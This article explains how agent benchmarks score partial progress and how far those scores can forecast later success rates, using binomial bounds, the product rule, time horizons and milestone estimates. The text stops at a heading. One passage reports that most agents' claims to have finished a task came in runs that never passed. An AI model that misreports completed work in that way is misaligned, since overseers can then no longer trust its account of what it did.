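# Forecasting benchmark success rates from partial progress on multi-step tasks

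## Success rates, progress scores and how each is counted

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In recent years the tasks have grown long. An agent may have to repair a broken climate-analysis program, collect figures from several colleagues into a spreadsheet, or play a video game to its end, and any of these can take tens or hundreds of actions. The main result reported is usually a success rate, which is the share of attempts or tasks that the agent completes in full to the benchmark's standard. An agent that does nine tenths of the work and then fails scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress. On hard tasks the success rate can therefore stay near zero through several generations of models, even if each generation gets further than the last.

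Many designers now publish a progress score alongside the success rate, measuring how much of the task the agent did even if it didn't finish. Forecasters would like to use current progress scores to predict later success rates. How well that can work depends a good deal on what the progress score counts, which differs considerably from one designer to another.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state plus a criterion for checking completion. A step is one part of a task that the agent has to do and a grader can check. A milestone is a checkpoint, fixed in advance, that marks the completion of one or more steps. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. A scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns during a run. A budget is the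 limit on the tokens, time or money the model may use in a run. A release is a model version that its developer makes available for testing or use, including a later version of the same model.

### A success rate at the floor

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks in a computer terminal, with 90 minutes for each task. Ten models solved no tasks when full credit was required. Two of those ten, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, also solved none when the pass mark was lowered to 95% of the credit. Both therefore had a success rate of zero, but Kimi K2.6 earned an average credit of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Grok 4.20 earned 0.10. Kimi K2.6 also had five near-misses, runs that earned at least 75% of the credit but fell short of the pass mark, and the best of them reached 94%.

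Zero is the floor of the scale, the end at which a score can no longer tell models apart. (The ceiling, near 100%, has the same defect.) Part of the trouble is plain statistics. If a model's true success rate on a task is p, and its runs are independent, the chance that all of n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% for ten runs gives

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

At one-sided 95% confidence, 0 successes in 10 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The model may be incapable of the task, or it may succeed one time in four. Even a model with a true rate of 15% fails all ten runs about one time in five. More runs lower the upper bound slowly. With 0 successes in 46 runs, the average rate could still be as high as about 6%, and it takes 299 straight failures to bring the bound below 1%.

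Change over time is similarly hard to detect. If the true success rate rises from 1% to 5%, the expected number of solved tasks out of 46 rises from about half a task to a little over two. That difference can't be distinguished from noise on a single pass through the benchmark.

Most of the information in such results is in the scores below the pass mark. Li and colleagues counted 50 passes at the 95% mark among the 782 runs in their study, and 241 runs with almost no credit. The other 491, well over half, fell in between, and all of them count as failures in a success rate.

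### How designers score partial work

The simplest progress score is the share of subgoals reached. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, split each task by hand into a sequence of K subgoals and defined a progress rate after t actions:

r(t) = the maximum, over all states sᵢ up to time t, of (1/K) · Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

Here f is 1 if the state sᵢ matches subgoal gₖ and 0 if it does not. For example, one task is to clean an egg and put it in the microwave. Its subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave, so an agent that only opens the fridge scores 0.25. A text-matching program does the grading. (For some tasks, such as editing a table, f is instead a continuous measure of how close the current state is to the goal.) Four of the paper's authors rated 60 runs for each of eight kinds of task without seeing the automatic score, and their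 average rating correlated with it at above 0.95 on every kind. This supports the matching program but is weaker evidence for the choice of subgoals, since the raters also helped choose them.

The progress rate did separate models whose success rates were near zero. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, and progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but succeeded less often (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues attribute this to the larger model often failing to issue the final "finish" action on tool-using tasks.

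Two features of the formula matter for forecasting. It weights every subgoal equally, so opening a fridge counts as much as the hardest part of the task. It also takes a maximum, so an agent that reaches a subgoal and later undoes it keeps the credit. *LiveCraft* (2026), which tests agents in an open-world survival game, has a similar rule. A program reads the game's state and records each checkpoint as the agent meets it, and the agent keeps that credit after its character dies. Survival is a separate statistic. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a language model to judge the subgoals and takes the best progress over k trials of the same task. That score never falls as k grows, so it is not comparable with an average over runs.

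Designers who think some steps matter more than others use weighted checkpoints. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 office tasks and gave each checkpoint a number of points. They also added a bonus for finishing:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns four of five points scores 0.4, and one that earns all five scores 1. Usually a short program checks files, websites and chat messages to determine whether the agent passed a checkpoint. For more open-ended deliverables, a language model grades the work against a rubric.

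Because of the bonus, half of this "progress" score is the success rate itself, so any correlation between the two is partly a correlation of success with itself. Doubling the partial score and subtracting the success rate removes the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the published results, succeeded on 30.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. Without the bonus, it earned 48.3% of the available points, which implies that it earned roughly 26% of the points on the tasks it failed.

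The same results show how much scores depend on the scaffold. GPT-4o succeeded on 8.6% of tasks in OpenHands, a single-agent scaffold, and on 4.0% in OWL RolePlay, which divides the work among several agents. With the bonus removed, it earned about 25% of the points in OpenHands and 19% in OWL RolePlay. Its success rate was therefore about half as high in OWL RolePlay, while its points were only about a quarter lower.

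Even when the steps are fixed, the score depends on the unit counted. *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, a 2026 benchmark of web research tasks, groups steps into checkpoints and scores the same runs in several ways. It has no bonus for finishing a task, but TheAgentCompany's formula, which has one, can be added to the comparison. In a hypothetical run on a task with two checkpoints, one with a single step and the other with nine, the agent gets the single step and six of the nine right.

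| Way of counting | Score of this run |
|---|---|
| Success: every step right | 0% |
| TheAgentCompany's formula, one point per step | 35% |
| Share of checkpoints with every step right | 50% |
| Share of all steps right | 70% |
| Share of steps right in each checkpoint, averaged | 83% |

A progress score of 50% may represent very different amounts of work on different benchmarks, even though none of these ways of counting is wrong.

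In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, an agent can earn partial credit on a subtask. A program inside the agent's working environment gives subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1, and the reward for the run is the weighted mean R = Σ wₖrₖ ÷ Σ wₖ. Some subtasks are scored pass-or-fail, such as whether all tests run without error. On others, the score is graded, so an agent reproducing a published figure loses credit in proportion to its error, and one playing a game gets the share of levels it clears. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the set to 77 tasks, tested 15 models, lengthened the time limit to three hours, and had the grader check the work every 30 minutes as well as at the end. On 30 new tasks, in which the agent rebuilds the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples of its output, the average score was 0.221 with pass-or-fail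 grading and 0.653 with graded rewards.

This reward measures the state of the work at the moment of grading, so it can fall during a run. Li and colleagues found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad later move can spoil a good position. AgentBoard's running maximum would have hidden those losses. The reward does not account for cost, which ranged from under $4 a task for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to almost $400 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test. It also depends on the time limit. A one-hour limit would have put hy4 ninth instead of fourth, because each of its steps takes a long time. *T1* (2026), a paper on training terminal agents, reports results on the original 46 tasks with at most 60 turns and one hour per run, so its figures are not comparable with those from 90-minute runs.

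Games lend themselves to a cruder measure, the furthest point the agent reached. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) takes the time at which the last checkpoint reached appears in a video walkthrough and divides it by the length of the walkthrough. Software detects checkpoints by comparing each frame on the agent's screen with stored images. The score ignores everything between checkpoints, and a character who arrives with no health left counts as much as one who is ready to go on. Progress scores also have a floor, since an agent that makes some progress but doesn't reach the first checkpoint scores 0%. The two best models of early 2025 averaged 0.48% across ten games, all of it from reaching the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land*, and scored 0% on the other nine.

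NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game, has a similar measure, as does the card game Slay the Spire, where testers can count the floors an agent climbs. The NetHack score uses records of human games to convert the highest dungeon level and experience level an agent reached into a percentage. In *BALROG* (2024), the best model scored 1.57% and several scored exactly zero. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with two sets of controls. The models averaged 0.69% when they chose single keystrokes and 1.98% when they chose ready-made skills such as "explore" or "fight". If a forecaster had seen only those two averages, reported a year apart, they would have concluded that ability had nearly tripled.

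When a task has no clear end point, designers score it with a rubric, a list of requirements that each carry points. *Bank-World* (2026) gives agents 25 banking tasks in each of two settings, with eight attempts per task, and scores each attempt with a reward q between 0 and 1. The mean reward is the average of q over the 200 attempts in a setting, and the full-pass rate is the share of those attempts with q exactly 1. Some requirements are mandatory, and failing one sets q to zero regardless of the rest. A low mean reward can therefore reflect either little work or a lot of work with one serious mistake. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that run across several websites, arranges its requirements as a tree and uses a language model to mark the lowest branches. It counts an attempt as a success only if every point of the tree has a perfect score.

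When a language model grades against a rubric, its errors affect the score. In Bank-World's conversational setting, Anthropic's Opus had the highest full-pass rate under both judges tested, but its narrow lead in mean reward, which includes partial credit, went to Google's Gemini when the judge changed. The differences were too small to settle which model was better. Some benchmarks limit the judge to reporting what it sees. In *PlaySuite* (2026), the judge only lists the milestones it sees in a recording of a game, with timestamps, and fixed rules convert the list into one of five levels. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, uses no judge. Programs check the calendar entries, orders, emails and other visible results, and the score is the weighted share of checks that pass.

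A rubric may not have a pass mark. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate research papers, and the grader returns a weighted share of the requirements met. *AgentTime* (2026), which collects the grading rules of several benchmarks, lists no pass mark for it. Such a benchmark has no success rate to forecast until someone chooses a threshold.

Pairwise ratings avoid the question of what a point is worth. A judge compares two agents' work on the same task and says which is better, and a statistical model turns these verdicts into a rating for each agent. In the Elo system, borrowed from chess, the chance that A beats B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, so an agent with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, publishes a rating of this sort next to its success rate. Pairwise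 ratings can distinguish between agents even when none of them produces acceptable work. But because the ratings are relative, an agent can climb by producing less bad work than its rivals, and its rating doesn't show how much of the job remains.

The share of an agent's actions that were good is a poor measure of its progress through a task. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 actions from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. The smallest model in their sample, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but still had a fairly high share of correct actions, because it gave up early on difficult tasks, before making many mistakes. In failed runs on one set of tool-using tasks, 64% of the actions were correct. Anyone forecasting success therefore needs to know whether a score measures the quality of each action or how much of the task the agent completed.

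### Predicting a run and forecasting a release

Someone with a progress score might want to estimate how often a current model succeeds, predict how an unfinished run will end, or forecast how later models will do. There is good evidence about unfinished runs, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence about later models.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, by Li and colleagues, reports half-hourly checks of the reward within runs. Across 693 of the 1,145 scored runs, the mean reward rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. After the 30-minute check, 267 of these runs gained more than 0.05, and 60 (about 9% of the 693) first crossed the 95% pass mark. Of those 60, 38 crossed it after the first hour. A low reward at 30 minutes is therefore a poor reason to assume a run will fail, at least with a three-hour budget. The agent's own claim to have finished is an even worse guide to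 the outcome, since 92% of all such claims came in runs that never passed.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the outcome of a run directly, before it finishes, to save money. Running a strong model through a benchmark once can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and many runs seem decided well before they stop. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fixed a software bug with a one-line change at step 23, then tested it for 22 more steps. The method trains two classifiers, one to predict success and one to predict failure, on past runs by other agents on the same benchmark. The results of these runs are known, and each run is cut into successively longer opening segments. The inputs include counts of edits and tests, error messages, repeated actions, the text of the agent's commands and, where the benchmark publishes a reference solution, the overlap with it.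 Both classifiers then score a new agent's run after every step. If either score is high enough, the method stops the run and uses the prediction as the result.

Shi and colleagues tested this by holding out one agent at a time and training on the rest, with more than 21,000 runs in all. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the classifiers stopped 35% of runs early and were right about 95% of those. Stopping early cut steps by 26% and input tokens by 33%, and it changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. On two other benchmarks, which cover terminal work and tool use, accuracy at the recommended settings was between 89% and 97%, and steps fell by roughly 18% to 25%.

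Those accuracies cover only the runs that the classifiers stopped. The classifiers never reached the required confidence on the other two thirds of the SWE-bench runs. They were also much better at predicting failure than success. On the tool-use benchmark, the success classifier almost never reached the required confidence, so nearly all the savings came from stopping runs that were predicted to fail. Where most runs fail, a prediction of failure is right fairly often by default. The success classifier was also less accurate when the scaffold was unfamiliar. On terminal tasks, its predictions were right 83% of the time when only the model was unfamiliar and 69% when the scaffold was. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for quick comparisons during development, but full runs for any published score.

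None of this shows that progress predicts the next model's success. The classifiers need data from the new agent's runs, which don't exist for a model that hasn't been built. Holding out one agent at a time also doesn't test forward prediction, because when the held-out agent was an old one, the training data still included newer agents. A backtest would have to fit the method only on models released earlier and compare its predictions with the results of later ones.

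A more basic problem is that progress can strongly predict success among runs of one release and still have no relation to success rates across releases. Suppose a task has ten equal steps. With the old release, 10% of runs finish and the rest get stuck after step 2, so mean progress is 28%. With the new release, 10% finish and the rest get stuck after step 6, so mean progress is 64%. Mean progress has more than doubled, but the success rate has not changed. In the old release, every run that completed step 3 went on to finish. Applied to the new release, that rule predicts success for every run and is wrong for 90% of them. A real change of model is unlikely to be this extreme.

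In the first *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the rank correlation between success rate and mean reward was 0.74 across 17 models from the same period, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this agreement results from the scoring, because each passed run adds at least 0.95 to the total used to calculate mean reward. The correlation also compares each model's progress only with its own success, not with that of a later model.

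Li and colleagues claim that near-misses are likely to be an early signal of later gains in the success rate. This is a reasonable guess, given that their 17 models produced 90 near-misses and only 50 passes. Testing it requires results from a series of model releases on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and budget, which the two editions of their benchmark do not provide. Grok 4.5 led the first edition with 28.3% of 46 tasks in 90 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra led the second with 48.1% of 77 tasks in three hours, after the team had repaired faults in the original set. How much of that difference is due to the models cannot be determined from these two figures alone.

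## How small gains at each step become large gains in whole-task success

The simplest model of a long task has n steps, all of which the agent must complete in order. It completes each one with the same probability p, regardless of how the earlier ones went, and a single failure ends the run. The success rate is then

success rate = pⁿ

Average progress follows from the same assumptions. The agent gets through at least k steps with probability pᵏ. Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to k = n gives the average number of steps completed before the first failure:

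average steps completed = p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

For a task of 20 steps, the two formulas give:

| Reliability per step (p) | Average steps completed | Share of the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 61% | 36% |
| 0.98 | 16.3 | 81% | 67% |

Progress rises by about 20 points from each row to the next, while the success rate rises by 11 points, then 24, then 31. Their growth differs much more at lower values of p. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, average progress goes from one step to four, while the success rate goes from one in a million to about 1%. An agent with p = 0.80 still has a 59% chance of solving none of the tasks on a benchmark of 46 such tasks with one run each.

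Average progress therefore rises before the success rate does when the agent is likely to make several errors over the length of the task. When p is high, the success rate is roughly e^(−n(1 − p)), where n(1 − p) is the number of errors the agent would make on average if it attempted every step. This gives a success rate of about 2% with four expected errors and 37% with one. On a five-step task, an agent with p = 0.80 would make only one error on average. It already has a success rate of 33% and average progress of 54%, so a progress score gives little early warning on a task that short.

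The table assumes that progress stops at the first failure. Some benchmarks let the agent carry on and credit the share of all steps it got right, which averages p in this model. An agent with p = 0.80 would then have a progress score of 80% instead of 20%, but its success rate would still be 1%.

### All-or-nothing scoring and "emergent" abilities

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether large language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that researchers can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the reported jumps result from the choice of metric.

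The product rule applies to tokens, the digits or word fragments that a model outputs one at a time. Suppose that the chance p of getting a token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all are right, accuracy is about p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Another metric, the number of tokens that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, is about L(1 − p) and improves smoothly.

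Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As model size increased, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers appeared to jump, while the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell steadily. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, so part of the apparent floor came from having too few questions. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

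Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under one of two metrics, an exact match with the target text or a right-or-wrong mark on a multiple-choice question. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how much of BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. In a more direct test, the jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed on multiple-choice questions disappeared when the team scored the probabilities the models gave to the answers. The team also created jumps in a network that classified handwritten characters. It improved steadily when they scored it on single images, but seemed to acquire the ability abruptly when they required several correct answers together.

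Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their exam results with their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text. Results on two sets of exam questions stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability the models gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, had the same threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained to add numbers fell into two separate groups, even under a continuous metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that metrics explain some of the reported cases but not all. This is compatible with the original paper, since Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that language models can't have emergent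 abilities.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises an objection that matters more for forecasting: people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and it isn't clear that anyone can predict it from a smoother measure. Researchers who find a smooth measure after the success rate jumps may be benefiting from hindsight. A progress score is useful in a forecast only if researchers choose it before the success rate moves.

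### How long a task can get

The product rule can also be solved for length. If an agent must succeed with probability s, the longest task it can manage has about

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

steps. At a success rate of 50%, this gives 34 steps for p = 0.98, 69 for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A gain from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on single steps, yet it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

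One experiment tested how well models keep up a simple procedure that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, 86% of runs would still have been free of mistakes at that point.

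Reliability fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put artificial histories into the conversation and varied the share of wrong totals in them. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that long inputs alone reduce accuracy somewhat. This drop was mostly absent in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But errors in the history made both small and large models less accurate, unless the models reasoned before answering.

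If one error fails the task, the harm that past errors do to later steps can't reduce the success rate, because any run that can still succeed has no errors in its history. That harm reduces only a progress score that counts steps after the first mistake, while harm from long inputs reduces both scores.

Models that reasoned first could also do far more in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the product rule, those lengths correspond to per-step reliabilities of 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between the three models, although GPT-5 managed sums 18 times as long as Gemini's. The conversion is only illustrative, since a model can add numbers in any order and doesn't have to treat the sum as a chain of steps.

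### A constant failure rate per minute of human work

Few real tasks come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured length by the time a person needs. The data came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and covered 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

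success rate = 2^(−t ÷ T₅₀)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

The curve fitted the results of AI agents about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the noise. The curve fitted the results of human testers less well. The testers succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

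In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandoned the constant failure rate after a reanalysis of METR's data. The new curve adds a parameter, k, that sets how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. The rate is constant if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. The change matters most far from the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on a four-hour task 6% of the time under the constant rate and 20% of the time with k = 0.6. But the longest task it can complete 99% of the time shrinks from 52 seconds of human work to 3 seconds.

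The data don't establish that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. It succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks overall. The constant-rate rule would then predict 30% for two-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 38% of them, even though its failure rate never changes within any task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that neither type of curve fitted to METR's data can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

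Zhao also found such a rise in an experiment with Qwen3-8B. The model had to work through a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. One version of each problem had 24 steps, and the other had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In the long version, it also did much worse on the second half than on the first. In a follow-up, most of the effect on the early steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Measuring p on short tasks may therefore overestimate it for the same steps in a longer task.

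### The same progress with different success rates

Under the product rule, each level of average progress corresponds to exactly one success rate. Without it, agents with the same average progress can have very different success rates. Suppose one agent always stops after step 8 of a ten-step task, while another finishes half its runs and stops after step 6 in the rest. Both have average progress of 80%, but their success rates are 0% and 50%. An agent that followed the product rule and had the same average progress would succeed about 66% of the time.

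Average progress sets limits on the success rate. Let m be the average share of steps completed. The success rate can't exceed m, since each successful run contributes a full score. Each failed run misses at least one of the n steps, so the share of failed runs can't exceed n(1 − m). With ten steps and m = 80%, any success rate from 0% to 80% is possible. With m = 95%, at least half the runs must have succeeded. On a task of 100 steps, m could be 95% even if every run failed. A forecaster therefore also needs data on where individual runs stop.

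Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable on each of nine easy steps and 20% reliable on one hard step. Its success rate is 18% wherever the hard step comes, but its average progress is 19% if the hard step comes first and 87% if it comes last. A new model that never failed the easy steps but was no better on the hard one would still succeed only 20% of the time.

Differences between tasks cause a similar error. If p is 0.99 on half of a set of 20-step tasks and 0.80 on the other half, the overall success rate is 41%. Applying the product rule to the average reliability, 0.895, gives 11%. A forecaster has to apply the rule to each task first and then average the results.

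An agent can also raise its success rate by correcting its own errors. If it gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt and then notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability per step is 95%, and its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. A new model could achieve this gain without making fewer initial mistakes, so a forecast that extrapolated only first-attempt reliability would miss it.

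### Comparing the parts with the whole

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to measure how far a long task departs from the product rule. A tester runs the agent on each stage separately, starting from a state in which the earlier stages are already complete, and multiplies the success rates. In their hypothetical example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time. The expected success rate is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes the whole task only 10% of the time, ordinary errors on the four repairs don't account for the shortfall. Peng and colleagues express it as a "horizon residual":

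horizon residual = ln(expected success rate ÷ observed success rate) = ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual near zero means the separate stages account for the result. A negative residual means the agent does better on the whole task than expected from the separate stages, perhaps because it can go back and repair earlier work.

The residual measures a gap without explaining it. The agent might have lost track of the goal, been distracted by a long history or damaged the files it needed later. The size of the gap also depends on how the tester divides the task, how much the starting states reveal about the solution, and what budget each stage gets. And it takes a lot of runs to measure. With 50 runs of each stage and 50 of the whole task, the approximate formula that Peng and colleagues give for uncertainty puts the shortfall in their example anywhere from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 10.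 Nine tenths of that uncertainty comes from the whole-task runs, because so few succeed. (Testers can also multiply stage rates to estimate a success rate that is too low to observe.)

Peng and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite two coding benchmarks that provide part of this comparison. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 chains of related bugs from Python projects, 304 bugs in total. The average share of bugs fixed was 58.9% when the agent started each bug with correct fixes for the earlier ones in place, and 36.5% when it had to build on its own edits. The gap grew along the chain. GPT-5.5 fixed 76% of third bugs when given correct earlier fixes, but 28% when building on its own edits.

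The share of chains with every bug fixed fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Since the agent attempted each bug separately in the first condition, 20.0% can serve as the expected success rate, and the horizon residual is only ln(20.0 ÷ 17.0), or about 0.16. Much of the damage from earlier errors occurred in chains that had already failed, so it reduced the number of bugs fixed without reducing the share of chains with every bug fixed.

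Jin and colleagues attribute 318 of 663 later failures to the agent's earlier edits, because the same model had fixed the same bug from a correct start. That count is probably too high, since a model that fixes a bug 60% of the time will sometimes pass one attempt and fail the next from an identical start. They also kept only sequences of bugs in which a separate model had fixed more than half from a correct start, so the success rates don't carry over to ordinary sequences.

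In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on larger tasks, 98 development goals from the histories of seven software projects. Their progress score combines the share of required new tests that pass with a penalty for breaking tests that passed before. When agents started each goal from the project's correct code, the scores were above 80%. When they built on their own code, the best average score was 38.0%. On one project, scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they broke more and more existing ones. These figures are progress scores, and Deng and colleagues did not multiply the separate results into an expected success rate, so the gap is not a horizon residual.

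A goal counts as resolved only if every test passes, and a typical goal has about 17 new tests and over 6,000 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks a single old one scores 97%, and the goal is unresolved. Some agents ranked in opposite orders on score and on the share of goals resolved. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenHands scaffold, had the highest score, 38.0%, and resolved 8.5% of goals. Gemini 3 Pro, in Google's own scaffold, scored 24.3% but resolved 13.4%, the highest share of any agent tested.

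## Estimating a success rate that is too low to observe

Forecasts of later models' success rates usually start from a current model's rate, which is unknown if that model has failed every run. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts and one that succeeds once in 50,000 will probably both score zero on a benchmark of 46 tasks, but the first is much closer to solving a task.

One way to estimate such a rate is to keep running the agent until it succeeds. If the true success rate is P, this takes 1/P runs per success on average, or 1,000 runs at a rate of 0.1%. A single success still gives only a crude estimate. The typical error is about a third of the rate with ten successes and a tenth with 100. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) turned this approach into a procedure called PassUntil, which samples until it has collected a fixed number of successes,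 in practice as few as one or two. This is affordable for short answers but often not for long agent tasks. At the costs per task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a thousand runs of one task would cost from a few thousand dollars to almost $400,000.

### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper approach in 2024, as part of a project to test models for dangerous capabilities. The tester fixes a sequence of milestones, starts the agent from a state in which the earlier ones are already complete, and measures how often it reaches the next. Multiplying these rates gives the estimate:

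P = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone once the first is complete.

Suppose an agent has to reproduce a software bug, find its cause and write a fix that passes every test. It reproduces the bug in 20 of 100 samples. Starting with the bug already reproduced, it finds the cause in 10 of 100. Starting with the cause known, it writes a working fix in 10 of 100. The estimated success rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%, or one run in 500. At that rate, 100 full runs would have an 82% chance of producing no successes. The 300 samples take about as much compute as 100 full runs, because each covers only about a third of the task.

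The gain in precision comes from replacing one rare event with several common ones. With N samples, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

- full runs: (1/P − 1) ÷ N
- milestones: approximately Σ(1/pᵢ − 1) ÷ N, where pᵢ is the success rate at milestone i

In the example, the numerator is 499 for full runs and 22 for milestones. With N = 100, the typical error is more than twice the true rate for full runs and about half the true rate for milestones. It would take over 2,000 full runs to match the milestone estimate's typical error.

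The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, although it resembles the product rule for independent steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a product of conditional probabilities is exact however strongly the steps depend on each other, but a product of average step accuracies isn't exact in general. Suppose half of an agent's runs start with a good plan and pass both of two steps, and the other half fail both. Multiplying the average accuracy of 50% on each step gives 25%, but the true success rate is 50%. The conditional probabilities give the correct rate because 50% of runs pass the first step and 100% of those pass the second.

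To measure the conditional rates accurately, the tester has to start the agent from states that its own runs would reach. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions for the earlier milestones. A tidy starting state can make the next stage easier, and Jin and colleagues' agents fixed far more bugs when they started from correct code than when they built on their own code. Peng and colleagues, whose horizon residual relies on the same multiplication, add that an agent may solve the first stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the reference solution from which the second stage starts. The measured rates might then come from stages that could never occur in the same run.

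The alternative is to save the agent's own successful runs and restart from one chosen at random. This keeps the starting states realistic, but when few runs pass the first milestone, every later estimate depends on those few.

Some tasks avoid these problems. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes estimating reliability on a random subset of steps before attempting the whole task. The prompt prescribed the strategy, so the researchers knew the correct input and output of every step in advance and could test any step on its own.

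### Expert best-of-N

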